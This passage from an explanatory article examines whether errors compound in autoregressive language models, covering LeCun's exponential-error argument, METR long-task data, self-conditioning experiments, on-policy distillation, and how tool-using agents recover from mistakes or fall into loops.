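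(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 37 per cent at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent at 10,000. On his slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula describes a policy that never recovers from a mistake and is scored only on whether the whole rollout succeeds. It does not depend on exposure bias, because the first mistake already counts as failure, whatever the error rate afterwards. Exposure bias affects the result only if the model could otherwise have repaired the mistake.

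Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the premises: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of changing one premise at a time. The average error rate is 0.001 per token in every row.

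| Assumption | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no repair | 37% | 0.005% |
| All errors fall in 1% of answers, where a tenth of tokens are wrong | 99% | 99% |
| Only errors at 50 key tokens matter | 95% | 95% |
| After an error, each further token has a 1% chance of repairing it | 91% | 91% |

The second row resembles the case of the driver who errs only in fog. In the third, long answers depend on a small number of decisions, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) suggests. How much this helps depends on how the number of decisions grows with length. If an answer ten times as long contains ten times as many decisions, the decline is still exponential, but slower.

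The last row uses Miranda's proposed model, in which the text can move on and off track repeatedly. With a repair probability of r per token, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r) as the text gets longer. An answer counts as correct in this model if it ends on track, which suits a worked solution but not a computer program in which every line must be right. Miranda suggests testing this model against LeCun's but reports no results.

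A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* defends a weaker version of the argument by analogy with behavioural cloning. A long output takes the model into text unlike any it has trained on, where nothing guarantees good behaviour. They expect the difficulty to vary with the kind of text. The internet contains many small grammatical errors followed by correct sentences, so a model can learn to recover from one. Scientific papers leave out most of the failed attempts behind them, so they offer few examples of recovery. Another participant replies that models can already revise a wrong answer while reasoning in writing, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise.

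### What long tasks reveal about the error rate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Its November 2026 update found that frontier models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). A week's work almost certainly takes a model far more than 10,000 tokens, so the model cannot be making unrepaired errors at a rate of one in 1,000 tokens.

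This result alone can't distinguish a model that repairs its errors from one that makes very few. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange LeCun's formula to give the number of steps a model completes with probability s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the formula gives even odds of completing a task of 69 steps. With a rate of 0.1 per cent, it gives the same odds for 693 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that can be completed at those odds. Exponential progress on long tasks is therefore consistent with the formula, but it contradicts the conclusion that only a redesign could help.

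A better test of a constant error rate is how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-day task would then have a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve which implied that every model's failure rate fell during the task.

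But the same curve appears if every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. If agents fail at a rate of 10 per cent an hour on half the tasks and 50 per cent an hour on the rest, their average success rate is 70 per cent on one-hour tasks, 53 per cent on two-hour tasks and 43 per cent on three-hour tasks. When all the tasks are treated as equally hard, the failure rate seems to fall from 30 per cent in the first hour to 24 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third. Zhao (2026) proves more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that a curve of this kind is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

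Zhao then ran an experiment in which every step could be checked. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. The prompt came from *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026), which attributes errors on such repetitive tasks to small inaccuracies inside the network that add up until they cross a threshold.

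Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 of these problems, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered a second model's success rate on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points; that model was gpt-oss-20b.

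So the error rate varied, even for identical steps. Earlier mistakes in the answer can't be the cause, because Zhao counted only runs in which all the shared steps were correct. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set the second half as a new problem, its error rate returned to about the level of the short version. A designer who saw only the final success rates could easily have mistaken the effect for compounding error.

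### When the context contains the model's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through 15 turns.

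The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline from the first turn had to come from the length of the conversation. This decline was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with more than 200 billion parameters. But even these models' accuracy at turn 100 fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This is compounding error in the strict sense, and the experiment is strong evidence for it because only the earlier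 answers changed.

They suggest that the cause is training to predict the likely next token. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose 99 per cent of the sums in the training text come from careful writers, who get 1 per cent wrong, and the rest come from careless writers, who get 30 per cent wrong. A model that has learned the correct probabilities for this text gives an error a probability of 1.3 per cent at the start, 8 per cent after one wrong sum and 27 per cent after two in a row, because each error makes it more likely that the writer is careless. If the model then gets a sum wrong in its own text, it becomes more likely to get the next one wrong, just as if a careless writer had made the first error. The cloned driver that copies its own past braking goes wrong in the same way.

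Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on was stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The program also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and the models worked on each new turn without referring to their old answers. The experiment does not separate the two reasons, but limiting other models to the most recent turns also helped, which supports the second. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks used up context and contained errors.

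Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without reasoning, whereas with it GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Newer models have since overtaken both. If LeCun's formula held, GPT-5's result would imply about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

Models may still fail to notice their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66 per cent of questions correctly and then corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors without outside help. The strongest model answered 94 per cent correctly but corrected only 16.7 per cent of its errors. The errors that stronger models make may be harder to find. Even so, the strongest model would have far fewer wrong answers after correction, about 5 per cent compared with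 25 per cent for GPT-3.5, if neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Errors are easier to repair when an outside signal reveals them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered when the game reported an error, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when they missed a preparation or forgot a detail and the game gave no message. The repair probability r in Miranda's model is therefore likely to differ between a program that fails its tests and a plan with an unnoticed gap.

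### On-policy distillation

If the expert is another language model, a designer can have it judge the learner's own text. This is on-policy distillation. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, studied the method with several choices of loss, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version:

1. The student, usually a smaller model, writes an answer to a prompt.
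2. The teacher reads the answer once and calculates the probability it would have given to each token, given the student's text up to that point.
3. Each token receives the score log π_teacher(a | s) − log π(a | s), where a is the token, s is the text before it, and π is the student.
4. The program makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely, and the student writes new answers.

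If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the score is −2.3 if the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.59 if the teacher gives it 0.9. The average score over the student's possible choices is never positive, and is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. The negative of this average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

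Thinking Machines Lab cites DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. Both methods train on the learner's own states, but in on-policy distillation the teacher scores the token the student chose instead of supplying its own. On-policy distillation also normally trains only on newly generated answers, so DAgger's proof, which relies on refitting to all the old data, does not carry over directly. Unlike a human expert, the teacher model does not get tired, and it can label every token of a long answer in one pass.

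On-policy distillation can produce large gains. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the Qwen team on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. A student trained only on teachers' answers scored 55.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours. In the lab's own test, a student trained on 400,000 written solutions improved from 60 to 70 per cent after on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that reaching 70 per cent by further training on written solutions would have required about two million solutions in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

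These figures are good evidence that the method is efficient, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from less exposure bias. Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own text, so it must need more compute for another reason, probably because it gives one score per answer instead of one per token. The comparison with written solutions changes the teacher and the loss as well as the states, and the two-million figure is an extrapolation. A cleaner test would train on the teacher's text and on the student's with the same teacher and loss, then compare results at different answer lengths.

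One of the lab's examples also shows a weakness. The student treated a question about how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan as simple arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began this approach but did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it followed naturally from the preceding text. The scores locate the original mistake well, but they may not teach the student to recover from it, since the teacher also predicts how a mistaken text would continue. DAgger's expert driver, by contrast, steers back to the lane. A teacher that showed self-conditioning could even reward further errors.

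This may matter more in long answers, where the student has more time to drift from anything the teacher would write. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of recent research, reports that scoring one token at a time is surprisingly brittle over long horizons. Developers still use the method widely. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, each of which scored the student's own rollouts, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

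### Agents that learn from transcripts

A language-model agent also uses tools. It might search a website or run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. The state is now the whole transcript, including tool results, and an action is a message or a tool call. A designer can clone an expert agent from its transcripts.

When a language model acts on a computer, the designer no longer knows exactly where each action leads, as they would with plain text. If the expert always opens the right file at the first attempt, its transcripts contain no error messages for missing files, so a clone that mistypes a file name enters a state the expert never visited. The clone is still better prepared than a cloned driver, because its earlier training on internet text included many error messages and their solutions. But keeping only the shortest and cleanest transcripts would remove examples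 of recovery. A designer could instead keep transcripts with mistakes and leave the mistaken actions out of the loss, so that the model learns only the corrections. Noise injection similarly records the action the expert intended instead of the noisy action that was carried out.

Agents get stuck in ways that resemble compounding error. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20 per cent of the failures in GAIA, 33 per cent in WebShop and 48 per cent in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because it is impossible to tell from the notes whether the agent would have succeeded without the earlier mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents based on small models often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. More capable models seem to handle mistakes better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete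 Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared failed runs by an older and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much more likely to adapt to a mistake than to repeat it.

Shortening the transcript is one possible remedy. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) hypothesizes that a model's own earlier output can make it less reliable even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem. The method replaces the context with a summary after each stretch of reasoning and trains the model to continue as it would from a short context, so the expert is the same model under easier conditions. But a summary can leave out something important. *DeLoop* (2026) found that compressing the context made agents more likely to repeat work they had already done.

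*DeLoop* instead uses the agent's own rollouts to correct this behaviour. It defines a loop as a repeated action that returns the same result as before. A program finds loops in the agent's transcripts and pairs each repeated action with a later one that made progress. Training then makes the better action more likely in that state. With Qwen3-8B, this cut loops from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent without expert labels. The method works because a program can recognise repetition, but it would not detect a wrong assumption that the agent acts on only once.

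For such mistakes, a stronger model can label the states the agent reaches, either by scoring each token or by taking over and completing the task. Copying the transcript is easy, but before the stronger model can take over, the tools must also be restored to their condition at that point. This restoration is easy for files in a test environment but impossible for an email the agent has already sent.
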